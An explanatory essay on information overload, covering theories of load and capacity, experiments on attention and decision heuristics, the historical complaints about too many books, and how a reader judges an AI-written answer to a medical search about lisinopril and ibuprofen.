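# Information overload and how people judge the answers they find online

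## What information overload is, and what it means to judge an answer

Information overload occurs when a person has more information than they can process in the time available, so that further information makes their decisions worse. Researchers in psychology, management, marketing and information science have studied it since the 1960s but have not settled how common it is. Other research covers how people decide whether to believe the information they find. Both problems arise whenever someone looks something up online.

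Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, has hurt her back and wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen. She has twenty minutes before the pharmacy closes. Her search returns ten links, including a hospital's page, a pharmacy chain, a drug-interaction checker and a forum. Above them is a machine answer, which is a direct answer that an AI system writes, either in a chatbot or above search results. On one page she reads that ibuprofen works well for back pain. On another she reads that taking the two drugs together can strain the kidneys and make the blood-pressure treatment less effective. A third page is about paracetamol.

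The question about overload is whether she would decide better with three texts than with eleven, and the question about judgement is how she can tell whether the paragraph at the top is right. The machine answer connects the two questions because it is a filter, meaning anything that selects information before a person sees it, such as an editor, a ranking or a feed. It cuts her reading from ten pages to one paragraph, but she then has to judge a selection she did not make.

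### Load, capacity and where the phrase comes from

Information load is the amount of information a person receives for a decision. Researchers count it in items, attributes or options, and they have not agreed on which. Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999) noted that some earlier studies had counted cues, some alternative outcomes, and others had looked at how diverse the material was. The woman's load is eleven if the unit is texts, perhaps two hundred if the unit is facts, and three if the unit is options (ibuprofen, paracetamol, nothing). An experiment can raise one of these numbers without changing the others, so two studies of "more information" may not be testing the same thing. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that difficulty depends on how an interface structures and orders information as well as on how much it shows.

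Reference works often trace the phrase "information overload" to the American political scientist Bertram Gross and his 1964 book *The Managing of Organizations*, but the idea is a little older. In *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology* (1960), the psychologist James G. Miller surveyed more than a thousand articles and thought he saw the same performance curve at every level of living system, from the cell to the group, when input exceeded what the system could handle. He suggested that overload might explain some everyday mental disturbance. Scholars had complained for centuries that there were too many books, but Miller's description of a human being as a communication channel with limited capacity, like a telephone line, was new.

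The phrase reached a mass readership in 1970, when the writer Alvin Toffler gave it its own section in *Future Shock*, drawing heavily on Miller. Toffler's main illustration is a factory worker who has to press a button whenever a red block passes on a conveyor belt. If the belt moves very slowly, the worker's mind wanders and they make mistakes. At a reasonable speed, accuracy approaches 100 percent. If the belt runs too fast, the worker falters, grows tense and gives up. Toffler then makes the task harder, first by having the worker press only when a yellow block is followed by two reds and a green, then by adding a choice among several buttons. Each change lowers the speed at which performance collapses.

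It's a vivid example, but of a particular kind. The worker can't slow the belt and risks a miss by letting a block pass unexamined, whereas the woman with the bad back can close a tab whenever she likes.

Management researchers turned the idea into a formula. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles from accounting, marketing, information systems and organisation science and found seven families of definition. The one they call classic goes back to work on organisations in the 1970s. Overload occurs when

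information processing requirements > information processing capacity.

Both sides of the formula can be measured in time. Suppose each of the eleven texts takes four minutes to read and compare with the rest. The requirement is then 44 minutes, but the woman has 20, enough for five texts, so she is overloaded under the formula.

The requirement may be less than 44 minutes. Eppler and Mengis define requirements as the information a person has to integrate to complete the task. If the hospital's page alone would answer her question, and she can recognise that it would, the requirement is about four minutes and she is nowhere near overload, even with the same eleven texts in front of her. The formula is true more or less by definition. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as a requirement, and much of the later disagreement is about this.

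Capacity is also hard to define. Eppler and Mengis report an early argument that capacity depends partly on load, since coping with a fairly heavy load raises a person's capacity up to a point. Roetzel (2018), in *Information overload in the information age*, separates limits of the mind, such as short-term memory, from limits of resources, such as time and budget. An auditor who reads every expense voucher but can't make sense of them has reached a limit of the mind, while one who never gets to half of them has run out of time. Roetzel complains that experiments with time pressure have let people read everything, which leaves the second auditor's situation largely unstudied. His definition also counts complexity, redundancy and contradiction as part of the load, so two pages that contradict each other on kidney risk may tax the woman more than six that agree.

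### The inverted U

The theory is usually drawn as a curve shaped like an upside-down U. The horizontal axis shows load, and the vertical axis shows decision quality, which is how close a choice comes to the best available one, by an outside standard or by the person's own stated preferences. With no information, the woman is guessing. The first page makes her choice much better than a guess, the second adds the kidney warning, and the third confirms it. At some point the curve peaks, and the stretch to the right of the peak is overload. There, each further page makes her decision worse because she mixes up which source gave which advice, forgets the warning she read first, or gives the forum as much weight as the hospital.

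Limited capacity alone does not produce an inverted U. In laboratory studies that treat people as channels, the amount of information a person transmits rises with input and then levels off. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (2026) models a person who faces N items and can attend to at most K of them. Once N exceeds K, extra items add nothing to what the person takes in, so decisions stop improving, but the effort and anxiety of sorting through the items keep rising. A longer feed therefore leaves the person worse off without making their decisions worse. An inverted U requires a further assumption, for instance that the surplus crowds out useful items, muddles them, or takes up the time needed for thinking.

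The curve also needs care because the psychologists who first drew it put complexity of thinking, not decision quality, on the vertical axis. Bryson and Driver (1969), in *Conceptual complexity and internal arousal*, describe an inverted U between environmental stress, including information load, and *complex cognitive functioning*. Driver and Streufert (1969), in *Integrative Complexity*, postulate an optimal load at which a person or group reaches maximum complexity of processing, and they extend the prediction to productivity only where productivity goes with complex processing. In Eppler and Mengis's later version, the axis is labelled "decision accuracy". This change relies on the assumption that more complex thinking leads to better choices, which is often but not always true. The woman, for example, may do better with a simple rule ("do what the hospital's page recommends") than with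 an intricate weighing of eleven texts.

The peak may also differ from person to person. Bryson and Driver showed randomly generated polygons to 40 male students, half of whom had scored high on a test of conceptual complexity and half low, and recorded changes in the skin's electrical resistance as a sign of arousal. When the students looked at pairs of polygons, the high scorers reacted more than twice as strongly on average (7.81 millimetres of pen deflection against 3.38) and looked for longer. Bryson and Driver wondered whether a stimulus can be called the same for both groups. Skin resistance doesn't measure decision quality, but the same question applies to information load, because eleven texts are a different load for a nurse than for someone who has never heard of drug interactions.

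Eppler and Mengis describe the inverted-U curve as disputed but "finally confirmed". The definitions don't support a claim that strong, so it is safer to treat the curve as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

### Three things under one name

Writers on overload often slide between three conditions that researchers measure in different ways.

Objective overload is information overload in the strict sense. To test for it, an experimenter gives people more or less information, scores their choices, and checks whether the scores fall as the amount of information rises. Perceived overload is the feeling of having more information than one can handle. Researchers measure it with surveys or interviews, and Eppler and Mengis list stress, confusion, pressure, anxiety and low motivation among its signs. Choice overload is the harm done when too many options lead a person to make no choice, choose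 badly, or end up less satisfied.

How people feel about a choice can differ from how well they chose. In a marketing experiment, *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974) tested three levels each of the number of brands and the number of facts about each brand. With more information, consumers felt more satisfied and less confused but made poorer purchases. Critics soon contested the result. Still, if the researchers had used only a questionnaire, they would have concluded that more information helped shoppers.

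The woman can have any one of the three without the others. She has objective overload without perceived overload if she reads all eleven texts and feels well informed, but takes the ibuprofen because she has forgotten the kidney warning, which she would have remembered after reading only three. She has only perceived overload if she feels swamped and miserable, gives up on the list, and follows the hospital's page, but still makes the right decision. The number of options can also do her some harm by itself. Suppose she goes to the pharmacy already knowing that she wants plain paracetamol, finds thirty suitable packets and calmly buys one. Her choice is sound and she never feels she has too much to read, but she is less content with the packet than if she had chosen from three.

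So we cannot tell from a survey in which most people report feeling overloaded whether they decide badly, or from an experiment in which choices do not get worse whether people are comfortable. Choice overload is also objective overload only when extra options lead people to choose worse.

### What makes an answer good, and what it means to rely on one

Suppose she skips the ten links and reads only the machine answer. Its quality depends on four properties. Accuracy is whether its claims are true. Completeness is whether it includes everything that would change her decision. Relevance is whether it addresses her question about her tablet and her back, rather than ibuprofen in general. Source support is whether each cited page contains what the answer attributes to it.

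An answer can do well on some of these and fail on others. "Ibuprofen relieves back pain" is accurate but, for her, dangerously incomplete. A correct warning about kidneys that links to the paracetamol page is accurate but lacks source support. A faithful summary of a mistaken forum post is fully supported by its source but false. These properties also differ in how easily she can check them. She can roughly judge relevance on the spot, and she can check source support by opening the link and reading. Accuracy and completeness are harder to check, because noticing a missing kidney warning takes much of the knowledge she was searching for.

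Instead, she makes a credibility judgement, an estimate of how far to believe a source or claim. She'll usually use a heuristic, a simple rule that uses a few cues and ignores the rest, such as preferring hospital websites to forums.

Researchers can assess how well people make such judgements by measuring discernment, the gap between how much a person believes true items and how much they believe false ones. If the woman rates true health claims at 80 out of 100 on average and false ones at 50, her discernment is 30 points. A friend who is suspicious of everything online might rate true claims at 50 and false ones at 20. The friend is far more sceptical but has the same discernment. A lesson or warning label that only makes people more sceptical can therefore look like a success if researchers count only the false claims people reject.

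Trust is an attitude towards a source, while reliance is acting on its answer. The woman may distrust the machine answer and follow it anyway because the shop is about to close, or trust it and still ask the pharmacist. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. If a system gets nine out of ten questions right, someone who accepts all ten answers makes one error of overreliance, and someone who rejects them all makes nine errors of underreliance. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer will, on average, accept 0.5 wrong answers and reject 4.5 right ones. Relying less on the system helps only if the answers a person rejects are mostly wrong, and even then the person needs a better source.

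### Where the two positions part

Decision theory contains a simple argument that overload ought not to exist. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) gives the result: free access to additional information can only improve the quality of a person's actions. Write U(a) for the expected value of an action a, and U(a | s) for its expected value once she has seen the content s of a new page. Then

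average over s of [ max over a of U(a | s) ] ≥ max over a of U(a).

A page that takes no time or effort to use can't lower an ideal reasoner's prospects, because she can always ignore it and do what she would have done without it. But *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* points out that people need time to review information and get confused when they try to process a lot of it quickly, which can cause harmful delays and errors in an emergency. The value of the information therefore has to be weighed against the time and effort of dealing with it.

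Researchers agree that attention is limited, but they disagree about how easily people can ignore irrelevant information. In the experiments reported in *Consumer choice and information* (Grether and Wilde, 1984), people screened out irrelevant information quite well, and the quality of their choices depended on how many attributes mattered to them, not simply on how many were displayed. Grether and Wilde found only weak signs of overload, when many attributes mattered at once. In 1987 the marketing researchers Kevin Keller and Richard Staelin concluded instead that consumers can't shield themselves when too much information is readily available, though a comment on their work, *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models*, argued that their data do not show this unambiguously. In more recent experiments, which the economist Ian Chadd describes in Newswise's *Irrelevant information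 interferes with making decisions, new research reveals*, irrelevant information took up people's time and mental effort, and they were willing to pay to have less of it.

Roetzel notes that one standard account of how people cope with overload assumes they can stop taking information in, which someone stuck in a meeting can't do. The woman at her screen can stop, but she can't always tell what to skip. She can dismiss the forum by its name, but she has to read to the ninth paragraph of the sixth page to find the only mention of kidneys. If cues such as a title, a source or a place in the ranking let people discard most of a surplus with almost no effort, eleven texts are no worse than three. If people have to examine an item to learn that it wasn't worth examining, each extra item leaves them less time to decide.

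## The case that overload limits decisions

The argument that overload damages decisions starts from the attention that reading uses up. Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, made this argument in a 1971 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015). He compared information to rabbits, which leave a neighbourhood short of lettuce when there are many of them. Simon argued that information likewise consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and they have to ration what they have.

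Most of the cost of information falls on the reader. Simon asked friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

From this he drew a test for any computer or new department that handles information. It reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more of what others used to receive than it puts out, or, as Simon put it, "listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention* gives two ways he thought a system could do this. It can store material that others would otherwise have to take in, or condense it so that it takes less time to read. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) retells Simon's example of a failure, in which a Foreign Office's teletypes fell behind whenever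 world events picked up. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the minister and the staff could read the output.

The machine answer above the woman's search results passes Simon's test if she reads it instead of the ten pages, but not if she also reads all ten pages to check it.

Martin Shubik, who was on the panel with Simon, argued that the best information system for small shareholders would not send them full accounts, since footnotes they can't follow make them easier to swindle. Karl Deutsch, another panelist, was warier of lean systems and wanted some redundancy, so that one bottleneck couldn't cut off important information. For example, a summary that leaves out a kidney warning takes less attention to read but may harm the reader.

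Simon was fairly relaxed about information overload. He thought common sense protected people from the worst of it, and passed on his father's rule never to sign anything in front of a salesman. But he worried about people's habits. He said that he and his listeners had grown up on the story of Abraham Lincoln walking miles to borrow a book, that most of them could not bring themselves to throw away a bound volume, and that some felt they had to read whatever reached them.

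### How much a person can hold in mind

George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) gathered psychologists' experiments on how much attention people have. (This is not the James G. Miller who wrote about input overload.) In one experiment, listeners heard a tone and had to name it by number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes.

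Miller measured the results in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and each doubling of the alternatives adds another bit. With 14 possible tones, each tone carried 3.8 bits, but listeners' answers never conveyed more than about 2.5 bits, which is enough to tell six tones apart. People could distinguish about four levels of saltiness in water and between 10 and 15 positions of a pointer on a line.

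These limits apply to things that differ in only one respect. When experimenters varied tones in six respects at once, listeners could tell about 150 apart. Web pages differ in dozens of ways, so a limit of seven does not stop people from telling a hospital's site from a forum.

The limit on short-term memory is closer to the woman's problem. People can repeat back about seven items, but an item can be a chunk, a group that the person has learned to treat as one thing. The experimenter Sidney Smith practised renaming groups of binary digits until he could repeat 40 digits in a row. Miller insisted that the limits on judgement and memory were different in kind, and suspected that they shared a number only by coincidence.

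Later psychologists have mostly lowered the number. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reconsidered Miller's evidence and put the limit at about four chunks. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, still give three or four, counting a familiar phrase such as "leather brief case" as one. But the question isn't settled, and Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a four-unit model with a seven-unit one. There may be no fixed number. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* contrasts the idea of a few fixed slots with a "resource" theory, in which people can hold any number of items, but each new one makes the rest less precise.

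Suppose the woman compares ibuprofen, paracetamol and doing nothing on pain relief, kidney risk and blood pressure. That is nine facts, more than she can hold in mind at once by any of the lower estimates. But she can group them ("ibuprofen works but clashes with my tablet"), write them down, or look back at an open tab. Miller's limit explains why comparing sources is slow and why people lose track, but not how many pages someone can read before their decision starts to get worse.

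### When a surplus does harm

Nor does scarce attention by itself mean that a surplus makes anyone decide badly. A small model shows what else is needed. Someone has to pick one option from a list. The options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they all look alike until the person examines them, and examining each one costs c, in the same units as value. The best of n such options is worth n/(n+1) on average, which is 0.5 for one option, 0.67 for two and 0.90 for nine. The expected net result of examining n options is therefore

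n/(n+1) − cn.

The nth option adds 1/(n(n+1)) to the expected value of the best one, and it costs c. It pays to go on until that gain has shrunk to the cost, which happens at about

n = 1/√c − 1.

If c is 0.01, the best number of options to examine is nine, because the ninth adds 0.011, slightly more than c, and the tenth adds only 0.009. Examining nine gives a net result of 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81, while examining all 24 options on a longer list gives 0.96 − 0.24 = 0.72.

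This is an inverted U, but the decline comes entirely from effort. The option picked from 24 is still better than the one picked from nine. Someone who can stop at nine gets 0.81 whether the list has nine options or 24, so they lose nothing from the other 15.

Anyone who argues that overload is a serious problem therefore has to explain why people can't stop or skip. Some people have a duty not to, such as a clinician who has to respond to every alert. Simon's compulsive readers keep going out of habit, which has a similar effect. People may also misjudge the effort involved. Someone who thinks examining each option subtracts 0.0016 from the payoff, when it really subtracts 0.01, will calculate that 24 options is the ideal number and end up with a net payoff of 0.72.

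A harder case for the other side is one in which people must read an item to learn its worth. Suppose a list has nine ordinary options and 15 worthless duds that look the same until examined. A person who decides in advance how many to examine does best with 15. The option she picks is worth 0.84 on average, or 0.69 after subtracting the effort of examining. If the list had held only the nine ordinary options, her pick would have been worth 0.90, or 0.81 after subtracting the effort. The duds make her choice worse even though she is free to stop and has calculated correctly, so this is information overload in the strict sense. Letting her stop as soon as she finds a good enough option raises both net results but leaves a gap between them, which closes if a cue identifies the duds without any effort on her part.

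### Rational inattention

Economists have a more general version of this model, called rational inattention. A person chooses what to notice before choosing what to do, and noticing has a cost. The woman might read the hospital's warning box word by word and skim the history of lisinopril. Formally, she picks a way of paying attention, π, to maximise

G(π) − K(π),

where G is the expected value of the best action she can take given what she will learn, and K is the cost of learning it. Examining n options at a cost of c each is a special case.

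The idea usually goes back to the economist Christopher Sims, whose 2003 model set a ceiling on attention instead of a price. As Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, set it out, the person can learn whatever she likes as long as

mutual information between the true state and her action ≤ C.

Mutual information is the number of bits a person's action carries about the truth, so its upper limit, C, is close to the channel capacity that Miller measured with tones. If C is fixed, higher stakes can change where people direct their attention but not how much of it they have.

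In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed 52 students screens of 100 red and blue balls. Each screen had either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal odds, and the students had to say which. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and been right every time, but only a very few did. A correct answer earned a 5, 40, 70 or 95 percent chance of winning $40, and each student did 50 rounds at each level of reward.

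Accuracy rose from 67 percent at the lowest reward to 75 percent at the highest. In a two-way choice with even odds, that is an increase from about 0.09 bits to about 0.19, roughly double the information. A fixed limit on attention can't explain this, because the students evidently had attention to spare when the reward was low. Some students stayed near 50 percent accuracy whatever the reward, while others were almost always right even for a 5 percent chance of winning.

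Some 81 percent of the 52 showed no significant departure from the general theory. That test is easy to pass, since it requires little more than that people make sensible use of what they notice and don't become less accurate as the reward rises. The popular version of the theory, in which the effort of paying attention is proportional to mutual information, did worse. It implies that telling 51 red balls from 50 is no harder than telling 60 from 50, but in another of their experiments the students found it much harder.

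In a further experiment, Dean and Neligh first had 28 students choose between a safe payment and a gamble that was slightly better in one state of the screen and worse in the other, so the students had little to gain by looking closely. When the gamble was the better choice, they picked it 28 percent of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid a lot in one state and nothing in the other, which made looking closely worthwhile. The students now picked the original gamble 56 percent of the time when it was the best choice. Adding an option had made them more attentive, which is hard to reconcile with the view that extra options simply use up attention.

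Caplin and colleagues reanalyzed data from three sets of experiments, including the one with varying rewards. They rejected the hypothesis that capacity is fixed for every task that involved counting balls or finding the most common shape. They could not reject it for counting correct equations, where people already did well at very low pay, or for judging the size of an angle, where higher pay brought no clear improvement. So capacity may be fixed in some tasks, but much of the apparent limit on what people can take in comes from how much effort they think is worthwhile.

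In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (2023), Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues asked how much people would pay to make an attention-demanding task easier. People offered more as the stakes rose, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had understood their own attention costs. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct the error. This weakens the "rational" part of the theory and supports the case for overload, because people who misjudge those costs may read too much or turn down a helpful filter.

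### From one reader to a whole society

Hołyst, Mayr and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim, which concerns whole societies. In *Protect our environment from information overload*, a two-page letter to *Nature Human Behaviour*, they argue that the information people live among is part of their natural environment and needs protection, as air and water do. They point out that factory smoke was once seen as a sign of progress. London's Great Smog killed thousands in 1952, and the Clean Air Act followed in 1956. Hołyst, Mayr and colleagues call for research, school lessons and "Clean Information Acts".

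Hołyst and colleagues rely on Roetzel's review for evidence of harm to individuals, which includes poorer decisions, lower job satisfaction and damage to health. This evidence is of mixed kinds and concerns people and organisations, not societies. Their figure for the worldwide cost, $1 trillion a year, comes from a 2011 commercial study.

Hołyst and colleagues hypothesize that, although one person may become overloaded gradually, linked individuals, groups and whole societies might tip into overload abruptly. Their example is the Italian blackout of 2003, in which power failures cut internet connections that the power network needed for its own monitoring, causing more power failures. This is a good example of a cascade, but it involved power failures rather than information overload. Hołyst and colleagues have no measurements of an information system tipping in this way, and say that researchers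 must first develop the measures. They also describe overload as a larger-scale version of Miller's seven, which is a stretch because Miller warned against treating even his own two limits as one.

The analogy with pollution is good in one respect. A factory doesn't pay for the damage its smoke does, and the sender of a message doesn't lose the time others spend reading it. An email that takes five minutes to write and one minute to read takes up ten hours of its readers' time if it goes to 600 people. Simon made the same point about the *New York Times*, although his friends, unlike the email's recipients, had chosen to subscribe.

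The analogy is weaker in other respects. People can often choose not to read, whereas Londoners in 1952 had to breathe the polluted air. Soot also harms everyone who inhales it, but the page on paracetamol is useful to some readers even if it is clutter to others, so a regulator could not simply set a safe limit on pages. The comparison fits best where people can't avoid the effort of sorting, as with an employee who has to read every message, or a searcher whose results are full of worthless pages that look just like the good ones.

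## The case that people filter and are rarely overloaded

Sceptics about overload think people treat most surpluses of information as they treat a university library with a million volumes. They don't try to read everything, and what they leave unread usually doesn't trouble them. In *Coping with Information Load*, a 1986 article for librarians, Rudd and Rudd distinguished the supply of information from the amount a person takes in. They argued that a growing supply affects people only if it changes what they take in, and that most of a library's collection goes unread because readers are content with far less than the maximum.

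Wilson called overload a phantom in 1976, and Tidline (1999), in *The Mythology of Information Overload*, concluded that it was a myth of modern culture. Tidline used "myth" as folklore studies does, to mean a story that helps a culture explain its experience and need not be false. Bawden and Robinson (2009), in *The dark side of information*, accept that overload is real but suspect that information specialists, their own profession, exaggerate it, much as critics sometimes accuse drug companies of inventing illnesses that their products can treat.

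Jacoby's 1974 experiments helped raise the alarm about information overload, but he later became a sceptic. In *Perspectives on Information Overload*, Jacoby (1984) argued that consumers can be overloaded but generally will not be, because they choose which facts to look at and stop well short of their limit. By then he had run experiments that let shoppers pick the facts they wanted from a large display, and most looked at only a small part of it.

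The Finnish researcher Reijo Savolainen found much the same outside the laboratory. For a 2007 article, he interviewed 20 environmental activists about how they kept up with events. Some filtered out useless material as it came, others withdrew by keeping their daily sources to a minimum, and many ignored what they did not need. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2016 whether they felt overloaded or liked having so much information available, about 20 percent said they felt overloaded and 77 percent said they liked it. The question measured only perceived overload, and it was slightly odd because a person can like having a lot of information and still feel swamped by it.

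Rudd and Rudd argue that so many experiments found overload because of how they were designed. Early experimenters treated people as communication channels, so they gave them a fixed amount of material in a fixed time and did not let them screen it. Toffler's factory worker is in the same position. Such experiments can show what happens when people take in too much, but not how often people do so when left alone. *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models*, a comment on Keller and Staelin's work, argues that their statistical method could have produced similar signs of overload even if consumers had an unlimited ability to process information.

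This is a good argument against assuming that overload is common, but a weaker argument that people decide well, because most of the evidence for filtering doesn't measure how good the decisions were. Rudd and Rudd found only one empirical work on library users, a set of three case studies in which people coped by narrowing their problem, and nobody had measured how good their decisions were. Rudd and Rudd also report anecdotes of students who avoid overload by avoiding the library or giving up soon after they get there. Those students are not overloaded, but they may well have missed the book they needed.

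### Stopping at good enough

Simon gave the sceptics their best-known reason to think that ignoring information is sensible as well as common, although the other side often cites his remark about the poverty of attention. He described *satisficing*, which means setting a standard, looking at options one at a time, and taking the first that meets it. The woman with the bad back satisfices if she follows the first page from a hospital or health service that mentions both of her drugs.

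The length of the list hardly matters to someone who accepts the first page that is good enough. If pages vary evenly in value from 0 to 1 and she accepts the first one worth at least 0.8, one page in five qualifies. She looks at five pages on average, and the one she accepts is worth 0.9 on average. Those figures are practically the same whether the list has 50 pages or 5,000.

Bad pages that look like good ones still slow a searcher down. If there are three of them for every ordinary page, she has to look at about twenty pages instead of five. On this view, the share of good pages among those she has to open matters, rather than the total supply.

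Rudd and Rudd describe cruder ways to filter. A library user may read only what has come out since 1980, or read the first few items and stop, which Rudd and Rudd call "skimming off the top". Skimming takes almost no effort, but its results depend entirely on how good the items at the top are.

### Deciding on one good cue

Satisficing is a rule for when to stop looking at options. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues studied *take-the-best*, a rule for when to stop looking at facts about those options. A person using it compares two options on the most valid cue first. If that cue separates them, the person chooses the option it favours and ignores everything else. Otherwise, they move to the next most valid cue.

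A cue's validity is its record in the cases where it separates the options:

validity = right choices / (right choices + wrong choices).

If one page came from a hospital and the other didn't in 100 pairs of pages, and the hospital's page was the more accurate in 90 of them, the cue "comes from a hospital" has a validity of 0.90. Suppose that a review date within the past two years has a validity of 0.75, and a list of references 0.60. The woman has two pages that disagree about ibuprofen:

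| Cue | Validity | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes from a hospital | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Reviewed in the past two years | 0.75 | yes | no |
| Lists its references | 0.60 | no | yes |

The first cue doesn't distinguish between the pages, so she goes on to the second, which favours page A. She stops there and follows page A. She never finds out that page B has references, and even ten more cues in favour of page B would not change her choice.

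In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, the method a statistician would normally prefer, which gives every cue a weight and adds them all up. They used 20 real problems, such as which of two German cities has more people or which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from half of the cases in a problem and then predicted the other half. Regression was right 77 percent of the time on the cases it had learned from, but only 68 percent on the new ones. Take-the-best fell less, from 75 percent to 71, and looked up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with the 7.7 that regression used.

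The usual explanation is overfitting. Regression estimates a weight for every cue, and when it has few cases to learn from, some of the weights reflect chance patterns that don't recur in new cases. Take-the-best has fewer quantities to estimate, so it is less prone to this. Its advantage should shrink as the number of cases grows.

A lead of three points is modest, but the sceptics only need a tie, since a rule that does as well with a third of the information shows that the rest is unnecessary. The bigger difficulty is that take-the-best's ranking of cues came from cases with known answers, and somebody had already picked out the relevant cues. The woman has no such record to learn from, and she has probably never found out which of the health pages she once believed were right.

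People also don't follow take-the-best as readily as the theory suggests. Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks tested this in 2003 by having participants choose between shares and pay for each cue they looked at. Most were frugal, but only a third followed every part of the rule, and many kept buying cues after they had one that settled the choice. This somewhat supports the worry that people can't stop looking, though in an experiment they may simply have been curious.

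### When knowing less helps

Goldstein and Gigerenzer argued that ignorance can be an advantage. They asked students in Chicago and Munich whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62 percent of the Americans and all of the Germans answered correctly. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and took that as a sign that it was bigger.

One question about two cities proves little, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. Imagine 100 cities and a person who has to say which of two is larger. When she recognises exactly one, she picks it, and is right 80 percent of the time. When she recognises both, she has to use whatever else she knows, and is right 60 percent of the time. When she recognises neither, she guesses. If she recognises all 100 cities, she scores 60 percent. If she recognises 50, then about half of all pairs contain exactly one city she knows, a quarter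 contain two, and a quarter none. Her score is

(0.505 × 0.80) + (0.247 × 0.60) + (0.247 × 0.50) ≈ 0.68.

She does better recognizing half of the cities than recognizing all of them, because each further city she learns about leaves her fewer chances to use recognition as a cue. This happens only if recognition is a better guide than the rest of her knowledge.

### Complaints from Seneca to Leibniz

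Sceptics can also point to a long history of false alarms about too many books. The Roman philosopher Seneca mocked people who collected more books than they could read, and recommended a few well-tried authors. PRI (2016), drawing on an interview with the historian Ann Blair, contrasts him with Pliny, who thought that some good could come of any book, however bad. The Swiss scholar Conrad Gesner complained in 1545 of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books". In 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that the multitude of books would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome, and Leibniz wrote at around the same time of a "horrible mass of books" that kept growing.

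Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, describes how Europeans used reference books to cope with the abundance of books. The alphabetical index dates from the thirteenth century, as does Vincent of Beauvais's huge compendium of extracts, which he justified by "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". Printing brought a much larger market for reference books. Blair (2011), in *Too Much to Know*, reports that one standard collection, the *Polyanthea*, went through more than 40 editions and reached 2.5 million words, and that the largest reference book passed ten million. She groups the techniques for managing information under selecting, summarizing, sorting and storing.

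Readers did much of this work themselves. The 257 topic headings in a 1508 edition of Erasmus's *Adages* were printed in no particular order, so one owner numbered them and wrote out an alphabetical index to them. Charles Sorel, a historian to the French crown, recommended marking the margins with a private code of crosses, circles and letters, so that a scholar could go back over in half an hour a book that had taken four or five days to read. The German professor Vincent Placcius published instructions for a closet with 3,000 hooks for slips of paper, each hook labelled with a topic.

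The complaints themselves may be weak evidence of overload. The New Republic's *What Google Can Learn from the Long History of Information Management*, a review of Blair's book, calls it hard to imagine that the humanists truly feared overload, since many made a living or a reputation from reference works. Gesner's complaint comes from the preface to his catalogue of all known books, and Baillet's comes from a guide to which books were worth keeping, which was still only half finished at nine volumes. Bawden and Robinson add that early writers mostly regretted being unable to read everything, and that scholars began to say they could no longer keep up with their own subject only in the nineteenth century. Blair disagrees, writing in *Information Overload, the Early Years* that readers after Gutenberg felt exactly the kind of overload that people feel today.

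Nobody can now measure whether those readers reached worse conclusions because they had too many books. The historical record does show that people worked hard to manage the excess, with patchy results. According to The New Republic, the humanists had everything they needed to invent the cross-referenced library catalogue but did not do so, and a truly modern one came only with Antonio Panizzi's rules at the British Museum in 1841. Leibniz, who had built himself a note closet like Placcius's, tried to catalogue a ducal library of more than 200,000 books, which closed the library for nine years. He got through about half, put the slips in a bag, and lost many of them.

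The aids that people did finish had their own faults. The Jesuit Jeremias Drexel complained that reference books left out page numbers, mangled names and passages, and relied on only a few authors. He told readers that they would drink "much more safely from the source itself", even if they drank less. Yet he assumed that they had some of these books to hand.

So the history counts against the idea that the internet created a new emergency, but it doesn't show that overload is harmless. People got relief because somebody built ways to manage the overload, sometimes centuries after the first complaints.

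### Filter failure

In a 2008 talk in New York, the writer Clay Shirky blamed "filter failure" rather than information overload. He argued that there have been more books than anyone could read since soon after Gutenberg, so abundance can't explain why people feel worse now. He pointed instead to a change in the economics of publishing. Printers had to pay for a book before selling a copy, so they had a strong reason to turn bad manuscripts away. Publishing online costs almost nothing, so the filtering has to happen afterwards. In his view, someone who suddenly feels overwhelmed should ask which filter has stopped working.

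The obvious reply to Shirky is that a failing filter is part of what overload means, because how much a person needs to process depends on what their filters let through. If the woman's search engine starts returning forty plausible pages instead of four, and she makes worse decisions as a result, she is overloaded because the filter failed. Shirky has usefully identified a cause of overload, but he hasn't shown that overload doesn't exist.

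His diagnosis favours better sorting over a smaller supply as the remedy, which suits people's different needs. The marketing researcher Ariely argues that a seller can't know in advance which facts a particular customer needs, and that a great many facts might be relevant to somebody, so the seller does better to offer an interactive system that lets customers select for themselves. This works for material that people look for. Bawden and Robinson note that email and other systems that push material at people feel different, because the recipient doesn't control when it comes or how much.

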